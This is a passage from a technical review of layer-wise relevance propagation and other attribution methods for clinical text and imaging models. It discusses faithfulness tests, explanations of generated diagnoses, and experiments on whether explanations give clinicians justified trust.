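The same work shows that the result of a test can depend on the choice of control. The researchers simulated cells in which they knew which genes regulated which others, altered one gene at a time, and checked whether LRP's scores picked out the genes it regulated directly. In one test they used only part of this knowledge, as they would have to with real cells, and looked at the few genes that responded most to each alteration. LRP clearly beat controls with randomly chosen targets, but did no better than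 chance against shuffled networks in which every gene kept its original number of connections. LRP had given high scores to genes that responded strongly to an alteration, without distinguishing those the altered gene controlled directly. Similarly, in a clinical test, LRP could highlight a note's medical terms far more often than a random selection of words would, yet fail to separate the terms behind the prediction from the rest. A fair control would use other medical terms from the same note.

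### The LRP studies compared

Neither the care-assessment study nor the mortality study tested AttnLRP, so the evidence for choosing between the two versions of LRP for a clinical encoder still comes from film reviews, grammar tests and gene data.

| Study | Model | LRP variant | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Şerbetci and colleagues | German medical BERT with pooled segments | CP-LRP | Removing the most relevant words first | LRP well ahead of integrated gradients, attention, gradient times activation and random removal |
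| Şerbetci and colleagues | Same | CP-LRP | One author's rating of 140 phrases | 86% in the right area, compared with 87% for integrated gradients |
| Li and colleagues | Separate transformers for notes, observations and monitor signals | Gradient times input with CP-LRP's two changes | Removing the least relevant inputs first | Level with integrated gradients on notes, ahead of attention |
| Taylor and colleagues | ClinicalBERT | Only the basic rule specified | None | Highlights on one passage |
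| Cheong and colleagues | LSTM on insurance claims | LRP for LSTMs | Simulated records with known causes | LRP and SHAP reliable, attention poor |
| *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* | Pythia, Gemma 2 and scGPT | CP-LRP and AttnLRP | Gap between removing the least and most relevant genes first | Both versions ahead of all other methods on all three models |

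## Explaining long notes and generated diagnoses

A discharge summary may mention heart failure in the history, the assessment and the discharge plan. One mention may be enough for a readmission model to make its prediction, and an explanation that scores each word separately can then miss the diagnosis. Clinical records also contain negations, shorthand and more text than many models accept. Generated diagnoses are also difficult to explain because they have no single score to divide among the input words.

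### Repeated findings

Let $m$ be the number of times a note mentions a finding, and suppose the model's score is

$$f=m-\mathrm{ReLU}(m-1)$$

The score is 0 with no mentions and 1 with one or more. With three mentions, it is $3-2=1$. Removing one mention leaves the score at $2-1=1$, so leave-one-out gives each mention an attribution of 0.

The epsilon rule also gives every mention a relevance of 0. Each mention gets 1 through the first term. The ReLU unit has a relevance of −2, and its value of 2 is the sum of 1 from each of three mentions and a bias of −1. Each mention therefore gets −1 through this unit, which cancels the 1 from the first term, and the bias receives the whole score.

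| Method | Each mention | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | none | 0 |
| Epsilon rule, bias keeps its share | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Epsilon rule, inputs divide the bias share equally | 1/3 | none | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from no mentions | 1/3 | none | 1 |

Giving each mention a third is sensible here, but spreading the bias equally works only because the mentions are the unit's only inputs. If the unit had 300 inputs, an equal division would assign a total of 0.01 to the three mentions and the rest to words that did not affect the score.

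Only removing all three mentions, which drops the score from 1 to 0, shows that the score depends on the finding. A team testing a readmission model should therefore remove every mention of a diagnosis at once, including synonyms such as "CHF" for congestive heart failure. Adding up the relevance of all the mentions also helps when each has a small positive share. If 20 mentions share the relevance equally, each gets only 0.05, so a less important word that occurs once could rank above all of them. But adding doesn't help when the epsilon rule gives every mention 0.

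### Negation and combinations of findings

Suppose a model's score for pneumonia is 2 when a note contains "pneumonia" alone, −0.5 when it contains "no pneumonia", and 0 when it contains only "no" or neither word. For the note containing "no pneumonia", SHAP assigns −1.25 to "no" and +0.75 to "pneumonia". A coloured display would mark "pneumonia" as evidence for pneumonia in a note that rules it out. Leave-one-out assigns −2.5 and −0.5, which looks more sensible, but these values add up to −3 while the model's score is −0.5.

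Neither pair of numbers shows that "no" matters only because "pneumonia" follows it. An interaction score can show this. For a set of words or findings $S$, it is

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

where $v(T)$ is the model's score when it receives only the items in $T$. For "no" and "pneumonia" together, the interaction is $-0.5-2-0+0=-2.5$. Interactions also reveal repetition. In the example with three mentions, each mention alone scores 1, each pair scores −1 and the three together score 1, so the total is $3-3+1=1$. LRP passes relevance through units that respond to combinations of words, but then divides it among single tokens, so the final scores don't show which combinations mattered.

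Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, used this formula to study five open-weight language models, four of them trained specifically for medicine. Each model chose from a lettered list of diagnoses, and the researchers measured the log-probability of one diagnosis's letter minus that of its closest competitor. In 500 cases from DDXPlus, a dataset of structured symptoms and histories, they selected eight findings per case and ran the model on every subset. They measured how much an analysis of single findings misses, but they didn't test LRP.

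| Largest combination examined | Model runs per case | Share of interaction strength | Invalid uses of evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finding | 9 | 18.0% | 0 of 11 |
| Two findings | 37 | 45.6% | 4 of 11 |
| Three findings | 93 | 100% | 11 of 11 |

The last row is complete by construction, because the researchers drew the 11 invalid uses from the analysis of three findings. The other rows show a real gap, since an analysis of single findings kept less than a fifth of the interaction strength and missed every invalid use.

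Most of the interactions were medically reasonable. For example, evidence for pneumonia should lower the score for asthma, and such conflicts made up 42.7% of the total interaction strength. Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions and judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. All 11 invalid interactions involved absent or negated findings. In some cases, "no recent travel" increased support for an asthma attack or for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The sample deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

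Removing a negated finding also needs careful interpretation, because deleting "no chest pain" withholds information about chest pain without indicating that the patient has any. Liao and colleagues repeated part of their analysis with "not specified" in place of the deleted findings. Suspicious interactions fell from 1.38 to 0.15 per case for BioMistral, but only from 2.38 to 2.17 for Qwen. Much of BioMistral's apparent misuse of evidence may therefore have come from the deletion itself.

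A strange interaction doesn't always decide the diagnosis. In a case of inguinal hernia, medically unrelated skin findings interacted strongly with abdominal pain. Removing the skin findings raised the score for hernia but didn't change its rank. In another case, removing a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, lowered Qwen's margin for that disease by 9.50, though it remained the top diagnosis. Family history is relevant evidence, but an effect this large suggests that the model was responding mainly to the name of the disease.

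### Shorthand, numbers and stray words

In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) studied explanation methods on ordinary hospital text. They trained ModernBERT, a recent encoder, on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each patient stayed longer than the median. They criticise both LIME and SHAP, but their experiments used only LIME.

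Among the ten tokens that LIME ranked highest in each of 20 summaries, the most frequent included underscores, numbers, "and", "Your" and "no". After symbols and common words were filtered out, the list contained medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy", an examination of the bladder. The filtered list is more plausible, but filtering can make an explanation less faithful. Filtering here removed "no", which can reverse the meaning of the words after it. The model may also have relied on the formatting, and the filter would hide that. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy, so some of the odd highlights could be faithful explanations of a poor model.

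In a deletion test on the same number of summaries, removing LIME's top one or two tokens sharply lowered the model's confidence, while removing tokens after the third or fourth made little difference. A display of ten highlighted words would therefore encourage clinicians to read meaning into words that barely affected the model's confidence. LRP displays could have the same problem, and a deletion curve for each note would show where to stop highlighting.

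The researchers also wrote an artificial note about a woman with diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chest pain, and made 500 versions of it by removing random words. For 86 of these, the model predicted a long stay with a probability above 0.75. One began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes, chronic disease" and scored 0.778. Miok and colleagues see this as a fundamental flaw in methods that explain a prediction by altering the text. That conclusion seems too strong for this example, because the broken note still mentions diabetes, chronic disease, pain and nitroglycerin, all of which could reasonably predict a long stay.

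LRP calculates its scores without altering the note and gives the same result each time, whereas LIME's random sampling can produce different explanations of one prediction. But LRP still scores individual tokens. Software that recognises "chronic kidney disease" as a phrase can add up its tokens' relevances to give it one score. Abbreviations are harder to explain because "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate, and a high relevance doesn't show which meaning the model used. A high relevance for a creatinine of 2.1 also doesn't show whether the model treated the value as elevated, or whether it would have responded differently to 1.1. Changing the number and running the model again would answer both questions.

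### Notes split into segments

When a model scores a long note in segments, the explanation should also show how much each segment contributed, next to its highlighted words. Suppose three segments have readmission probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and the final risk is 0.65, halfway between the highest (0.8) and the average (0.5). The top segment counts in both the maximum and the average, so it contributes 0.53, while the others contribute only 0.07 and 0.05. If software colours each segment on its own scale without showing these contributions, the strongest word in the last segment looks as important as the strongest word in the first.

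Splitting a note can also put "no" at the end of one segment and "pneumonia" at the start of the next. Overlapping segments, which the German care-assessment study used, make this less likely. Words in the overlap then appear twice, so the program has to add up their relevances. Cutting off a long note is simpler but loses information. Miok and colleagues kept only the first 1,024 tokens of each summary, so nothing after that point could affect the prediction or appear in its explanation.

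### Choosing what to explain in a generated diagnosis

When a generative model writes "pulmonary embolism", a blood clot in the lung, it produces a logit for each token. Explaining the logit for "pulmonary" doesn't show why the model chose "embolism", because "pulmonary oedema" starts with the same word. The model has already written "pulmonary" when it computes the logit for "embolism", so some of that logit's relevance goes to the model's own output instead of the patient's note.

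One solution is to explain the whole diagnosis. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the answer:

$$g=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(y_k\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{k-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_K$ are the tokens of the diagnosis. If a three-token diagnosis has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the sum is −0.38. This total is awkward for LRP to divide because it is negative and gets closer to zero as the model becomes more certain, so the most confident diagnoses leave the least relevance to distribute.

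*DeltaTrace* (2026) avoids this by explaining a difference between two scores. It scores the answer with the complete prompt and again with the selected words masked, then divides the difference among those words. If masking the clinical note lowers the score from −0.38 to −4.00, the method divides 3.62 among the note's words. A positive share means that a word supported the diagnosis. The result depends on the masked prompt, much as integrated gradients depends on its neutral input.

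Clinicians will often want to know why the model chose one diagnosis over another. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) adapted gradient methods to this kind of question by starting from the difference between two tokens' scores. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, did the same with AttnLRP. Their starting value is

$$\Delta\ell=h\cdot(w_{\text{wrong}}-w_{\text{right}})$$

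where $h$ is the model's final vector at that position and each $w$ is the vector that produces one token's logit. To compare pulmonary embolism with pulmonary oedema, the calculation should start at the second word, where the two diagnoses diverge.

The method works only if there is a clear point of divergence. Tan and colleagues studied mistakes by small Qwen3 models in mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. They looked for the earliest token that made the answer wrong and an alternative that would correct it. They also required a logit difference of more than 1, because rounding a model's numbers to save memory can shift the difference by about 0.5. A pair of tokens met these conditions in 40.7% of the mathematics failures but in only 17.0% to 20.8% of failures in the other tasks. Even then, they found the explanations informative in only some cases. These were not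 medical tasks, but a rambling discharge summary is unlikely to have a clearer point of divergence than a mathematics answer.

A lettered list of diagnoses, like the one in the audit by Liao and colleagues, would give LRP a clearer starting point, because each option's letter is a single token. But the explanation would apply only to the multiple-choice question, and the model might use the evidence differently when it writes freely. The order of the options can also affect the answer, so the explanation should be repeated with the list rearranged.

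### When reasoning comes before the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a model writes that the scan shows a clot and that pulmonary embolism is therefore likely, and then gives "pulmonary embolism" as its diagnosis. LRP may assign most of the relevance for that diagnosis to the same words in the reasoning. This may faithfully explain the last step, in which the model copied its own conclusion, but it doesn't show which parts of the patient's record led to that conclusion.

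*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) scores the contribution of every earlier token to every later one, so it counts evidence that reaches the answer through the reasoning as well as directly. For example, suppose the scan report supplies 50% of the score for "embolism" in the reasoning, and the final answer gets 80% of its score from that word and another 10% directly from the scan report. If the shares multiply along each route, the scan report's total share is $0.1+0.5\times0.8=0.5$. Counting only the direct route would give 0.1.

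Another option is to explain the probability of the entire response, including the reasoning, as *DeltaTrace* can. But in a response of several hundred tokens, the few that name the diagnosis may have little effect on that probability, so the explanation may mostly show why the model chose its other words.

Both approaches keep the written reasoning fixed, so they can't show whether the model would have discussed other diseases and reached a different diagnosis without the scan report. Generating new answers to the altered record would show this, but it takes many more runs because the same prompt can produce different reasoning each time.

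*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the reasoning into steps and estimates how much each step affects the probability of what follows. The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of steps. In tests on four reasoning models and five datasets, the estimates were more faithful than those of the alternatives. A team with access to the model could use this method to find the decisive step, then trace it back to the record with LRP.

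### Testing explanations of medical images and text

Models that interpret X-rays provide a stronger test, because software can realistically edit one part of an image. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether X-rays showed particular abnormalities. They kept only the correct answers that changed when they edited the abnormality out of the region experts had marked, but not when they edited the rest of the image. In these 3,940 cases, the marked region was necessary for the model's answer, so a faithful explanation should highlight it.

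Many correct answers failed these checks. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 84.7% of questions correctly when it gave no reasoning, but only 3.0% of all questions passed. Some failures may come from imperfect editing, but the model may often have reached the right answer without using the marked region.

LRP, one of the 11 existing attribution methods, did badly. The table shows how well the highlighted area matched the correct region when the models answered directly. The score is the overlap between the two areas divided by their combined area, as a percentage.

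| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| LRP, attention-based version | 5.67 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Covering parts of the image | 22.16 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.24 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| MedFocus, the researchers' own method | 54.28 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

The paper describes its LRP as passing "attention-based relevance scores" backwards and cites the original 2015 method. It doesn't mention AttnLRP or CP-LRP, so this result is little evidence about either. The scoring also put some methods at a disadvantage by keeping only the top 10% of highlighted pixels before drawing boxes around them. Choosing a better threshold for integrated gradients raised its average score from 13.24 to 26.40, but the researchers didn't report the same adjustment for LRP. The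 threshold probably doesn't fully explain LRP's result. On ImaGenome, only 22.6% of the area that LRP marked was correct, compared with 39.3% for gradient-weighted attention, which covered nearly all of the correct region but also much outside it.

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, provide more encouraging evidence for AttnLRP itself, though on everyday images and sounds. They used it to explain the logit of each generated token and found that most of the relevance went to the text of the prompt, an imbalance that tended to be greatest when the model was wrong. They then adjusted the model's keys and values during generation to move relevance towards the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5's average accuracy at judging whether an object is in a picture from 79.8% to 87.9%. The improvement suggests that the relevances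 reflect something the model uses, although it doesn't show that they identify the right part of each image. For a radiology model, a similar calculation could flag reports that depend more on the doctor's request than on the X-ray.

Medical text has no equally direct test, and different methods often highlight different words. In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this disagreement in a ModernBERT classifier for Alzheimer's disease. They trained a second network to produce a single explanation close to the weighted average of explanations from six attribution methods, not including LRP. They also converted the classifier's activations into features meant to represent one concept each.

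With both steps, the explanations changed less when the input changed slightly. But the paper mainly measures how stable and concentrated the scores are, not how often the original methods agreed or whether the model relied on the highlighted words. Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that the methods share.

The researchers also asked ChatGPT-5.1 to judge the highlighted text. Converting to single-concept features shifted the explanations' emphasis from instruction counts and patterns that looked like labels to recognised signs of the disease. The paper presents this as an improvement, but the classifier was right only 72% of the time at telling patients from healthy people. It may have relied on the label-like patterns, in which case the explanations that emphasised them would be more faithful, though less medically convincing.

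### Asking the model for its reasons

A generative model can also explain its own answer. This takes little effort and the result is easy to read, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model reached the answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does on 30 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, each describing a patient.

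They used GPT-4o to list the pieces of information in each question, such as the patient's vital signs, and to rewrite the question with one piece removed at a time. They collected 50 responses to each version and measured how much the distribution of answers changed. They also counted how often the model's explanations mentioned that piece of information as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two measures, so a model scores well if it usually mentions the information that affects its answers and leaves out the rest.

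| Model | Faithfulness | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.01 to 0.59 |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, but none of the scores is high. One question described a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, insisted that she was fat and refused food. Her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor would find vital signs a good reason and would not be able to tell from the explanation that her mental status had mattered more.

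These models are now old, but newer ones are also poor at reporting what influenced them. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 frontier models general-knowledge questions along with a user's suggested answer. They asked each model whether it had relied on the suggestion, then checked by repeating the question without it. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50, the level expected from guessing, to 0.66. When the suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the models reported relying on it no more than 31% of the time. Training raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. A doctor who types a suspected diagnosis into the prompt should therefore not take the model's agreement as an independent opinion, even if the model says it is one.

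LRP is not necessarily more faithful than a model's own explanation. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl and Eberle, 2024) compared LRP with words that four open-weight models selected as their own reasons, using film reviews, news articles about forced labour and claims about climate change. The models' selections were faithful when tested by changing the input, while the attribution methods tended to emphasise formatting and structural tokens. Such tokens may affect the output, for example by marking where the question ends, but a reader learns little about the evidence from them. Starting LRP from the difference between two answers might remove some of these tokens from the explanation, because formatting often supports both answers equally.

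For the film reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle asked for reasons only after correct answers, so those results don't show how the models explain mistakes. They also asked the models to select words from the text, whereas Matton and colleagues studied free explanations, which leave more room for invented reasons. The test in *Walk the Talk?* could compare LRP with the model's stated reasons on medical questions. Researchers could run LRP on an open-weight model, add up the relevance of the words in each piece of information, and see whether the totals or the stated reasons better predict the measured effect of each piece.

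### Access to the weights

LRP needs the model's weights and the activations from each run. A hospital that sends notes to a closed model usually receives only text, perhaps with some token probabilities, so it can't run LRP on that model. Xiong and colleagues tested only open models because many of the attribution methods needed access to internal states.

| What the hospital can obtain | What it can do |
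|---|---|
| Generated text | Remove findings and compare answers, or ask for reasons and test them as Matton and colleagues did |
| Text and token probabilities | Also measure the margin between diagnoses, or score reasoning steps as Wei and colleagues did |
| Weights and activations | Also run LRP, integrated gradients and other methods that use the model's internals |

The difference in computation grows with the length of the record. In the agent tasks that Tan and colleagues studied, the average input was 12,374 tokens, so leave-one-out would need more than 12,000 extra runs for each answer. Removing whole findings instead of tokens makes this manageable. A record with 30 findings needs 30 extra runs, plus 435 more to test every pair. If the generated answers varied randomly, each of these tests would have to be run several times.

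A hospital that uses a vendor's closed model could run LRP on an open model that gives similar answers, but the highlights would explain only the open model. Two models can agree on a diagnosis for different reasons, as with the diagnosis-coding network and its linear stand-in. The vendor could instead run LRP on the closed model and return the relevances with each answer. The hospital couldn't check that calculation layer by layer, but it could resubmit its notes without the highlighted findings and see whether the diagnosis changed.

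## Whether explanations give clinicians justified trust

A hospital can test whether highlighted findings affect a model's answer without involving doctors, but testing whether the highlights help doctors requires experiments with people. Many of these experiments ask clinicians how much they trust the model and count a higher rating as a success, but higher trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to warrant it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites an earlier review's argument that clinicians' trust should be appropriate rather than as high as possible. In this sense, doctors' trust is justified when they tend to follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

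### Measuring trust by what doctors do

Suppose a doctor would correctly predict whether 85 of 100 patients will be readmitted, and a model would do so for 80. If convincing highlights lead the doctor to accept all the model's predictions, the doctor will report complete trust on a questionnaire but be correct for five fewer patients.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided this problem by counting two kinds of decision separately. One measure, relative AI reliance (RAIR), covers cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right. The other, relative self-reliance (RSR), covers cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong:

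$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{doctor switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{doctor wrong at first, AI right}},\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{doctor kept the right answer}}{\text{doctor right at first, AI wrong}}$$

Ideally, doctors would accept 100% of the AI's correct advice and reject 100% of its incorrect advice. A doctor who always follows the AI accepts all of the correct advice but rejects none of the incorrect advice, and a doctor who ignores it does the reverse.

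In the experiment, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw the response of CORA, a system in which a language model retrieves medical documents and cites them. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's response and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%, but both depended heavily on how the physicians had judged the citations.

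| Behaviour | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice (RAIR) | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. On questions that three of them rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% when they didn't. But physicians were also far more likely to give up a right answer when they saw support. That gap was 57 percentage points, which is hard to dismiss even though the second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers did not assign support at random, so some physicians may have judged a citation generously because the answer had already convinced them.

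A busy clinician could easily mistake LRP highlights for citations. A highlight on "heart failure" marks words that are in the note, so it can look like a source that supports the prediction.

### Explanations that raise trust

A 2025 experiment compared three displays: a model's result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both the chart and a written clinical interpretation. It measured *weight of advice*, or how far a doctor moves towards the model's recommendation. A doctor who first estimates a risk of 20%, sees a prediction of 60% and settles on 40% has moved halfway, which is a weight of 0.5. Among senior doctors, the average weight rose from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the added interpretation. Among residents, it rose from 0.51 to 0.59 and then 0.73. Ratings of trust and satisfaction also rose. In the surgical departments, however,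 the weights were 0.48, 0.50 and 0.58, and chance could explain the differences.

Weight of advice rises when doctors follow bad advice as well as good, so these figures show that they relied on the model more, but not whether they relied on it more wisely. The written interpretation had the highest scores, which is a little worrying because a medically sensible commentary can make a recommendation more persuasive without adding any evidence about how the model reached it.

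Interviews suggest why clinicians like such displays. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular clinicians strongly supported SHAP, and many felt that its explanations agreed with their clinical experience. One approved of the high ranking of a blood marker for heart failure because "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance". Another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Agreement with a doctor's expectations suggests only that an explanation is plausible.

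*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies of clinicians using image models with explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. Only six of the 51 directly tested safety, meaning whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of the six found an improvement, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the predictions that the researchers had chosen because they were wrong.

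The two successful designs did more than display an explanation. One deliberately slowed the decision, and the other presented contrasting arguments for different answers. These are small studies, and the review rated 31 of the 51 as at high risk of bias. But when studies measure trust more than five times as often as safety, researchers can easily mistake explanations that persuade clinicians for ones that help them.

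### Whether clinicians notice a faulty model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is the largest direct test of whether explanations help clinicians recognize a bad model. The study gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician judged two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model and three with a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the image regions that the model used most.

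The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps marked signs of age such as low bone density, so they highlighted the skeleton instead of the lungs. An attentive reader could in principle have seen that something was wrong.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. This difference of about two points could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Heatmaps may have helped modestly, but most of the observed loss in accuracy remained.

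This result matters for LRP because the heatmaps seem to have been broadly faithful, since they highlighted the bones and the model was using age. A faithful explanation can reveal a fault only if the reader recognises it and then distrusts the prediction, and many clinicians in this experiment did not.

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues came closer to testing faithfulness in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They compared 16 methods for explaining a brain-tumour model and chose SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully. They recruited 35 neurosurgeons and trainees, who graded tumours first alone, then with the model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad colour map. Most participants graded all 25 scans. Average accuracy was 82.5%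 alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map added. The difference between the last two is too small to distinguish from chance.

The model on its own scored 88.0%, so the doctors ended up about as accurate as the model. Jin and colleagues found that doctors changed their minds only when the model disagreed with them, and that the colour maps contained no reasons or clinical descriptions that might expose a wrong prediction. The doctors also rated how well each map agreed with their judgement, from 0 to 10. In the paper's examples, the map for one correct prediction averaged 3.13 and the map for one incorrect prediction averaged 4.13. Two hand-picked cases prove little, but they show that a doctor who treated low agreement with the map as a warning sign could be misled. Doctors always saw the map after the prediction, when they had perhaps made up their minds, so an explanation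 shown earlier might have had more effect.

#### Written explanations

Doctors may find a written reason easier to check than a coloured image. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and gave each radiologist 20 cases. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

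Some of that advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations made no significant difference. The researchers note that this comparison excludes the cases where help could matter most.

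Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. When it came as a short answer, they followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct, so the reasoning didn't make them noticeably better at resisting errors. They did much worse with a list of five possible diagnoses, at 63.3% and 80.0%. Whether the explanation was correct had little effect on whether radiologists followed the advice, which suggests they were not checking it very closely.

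Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, studied a larger group and separated the results by whether the AI's prediction was correct. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles, with an AI that was correct on 10 of the 12 images each person saw. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output.

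| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Explanation written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation had the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points, because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If the effects stayed the same and the AI were right only half the time, the result would be a loss of nearly 4 points. The average improvement in an experiment therefore depends partly on how many AI mistakes the researchers chose to include.

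The 153 primary care physicians in the same study did a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' expertise protected them. This may be partly true, since medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more. But the physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

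It also mattered whether physicians saw the AI's suggestion before or after making their own diagnosis. When they saw it first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points with written explanations, the largest increase for any format. Each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions, so the measure is rough. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu suggests that experts judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat the explanation itself as evidence. Asking doctors for their own estimate before showing them a score and its highlights is a simple precaution.

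### The experiments closest to LRP on clinical text

Clinicians did not see LRP highlights on a note in any of these experiments. Researchers studying explanations of text models have mostly asked clinicians which ones they prefer. In *CHiRPE*, for example, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to design SHAP displays for a system that predicts the risk of psychosis from interviews. The system was trained on 944 transcripts from 24 clinics and was more than 90% accurate. The 28 clinical experts who evaluated the displays strongly preferred explanations organised around clinical concepts, especially those combining a graph with a text summary, over traditional formats.

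Organising relevance by concept makes sense for LRP too, because a clinician can judge "sleep problems" more easily than 40 coloured word pieces. However, CHiRPE also maps interviews to symptom areas and uses a language model to summarise them. If a classifier processes a summary, its word scores show how it used the summary but not what the summary left out. The experts' preferences don't show whether the displays helped them catch wrong predictions, but real-world testing could.

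Another survey also collected opinions about usefulness, asking 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, to compare LIME, attention highlights, similar patients and written rationales for models that process clinical text. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports what ten clinicians thought of explanations for a model predicting which COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, and lists LRP among the methods it did not evaluate.

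LRP appears in the human studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed. In the largest, researchers randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation for medical images. Counterfactual images, which show how a picture would have to change for the model to give a different answer, did better than LIME and LRP on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts. For text, the closest evidence still comes from Şerbetci and colleagues, one of whom rated care-need phrases, but nobody used those phrases to make a decision about a patient.

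*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included ten cases in which doctors saw explanations with shuffled feature contributions and were not told. An experiment on LRP could use the same control with a readmission model. One group of doctors would see only the predicted risk, a second would see the risk with LRP highlights, and a third would see the risk with the same amount of highlighting on the wrong words. If both kinds of highlighting had the same effect on decisions, doctors would be responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

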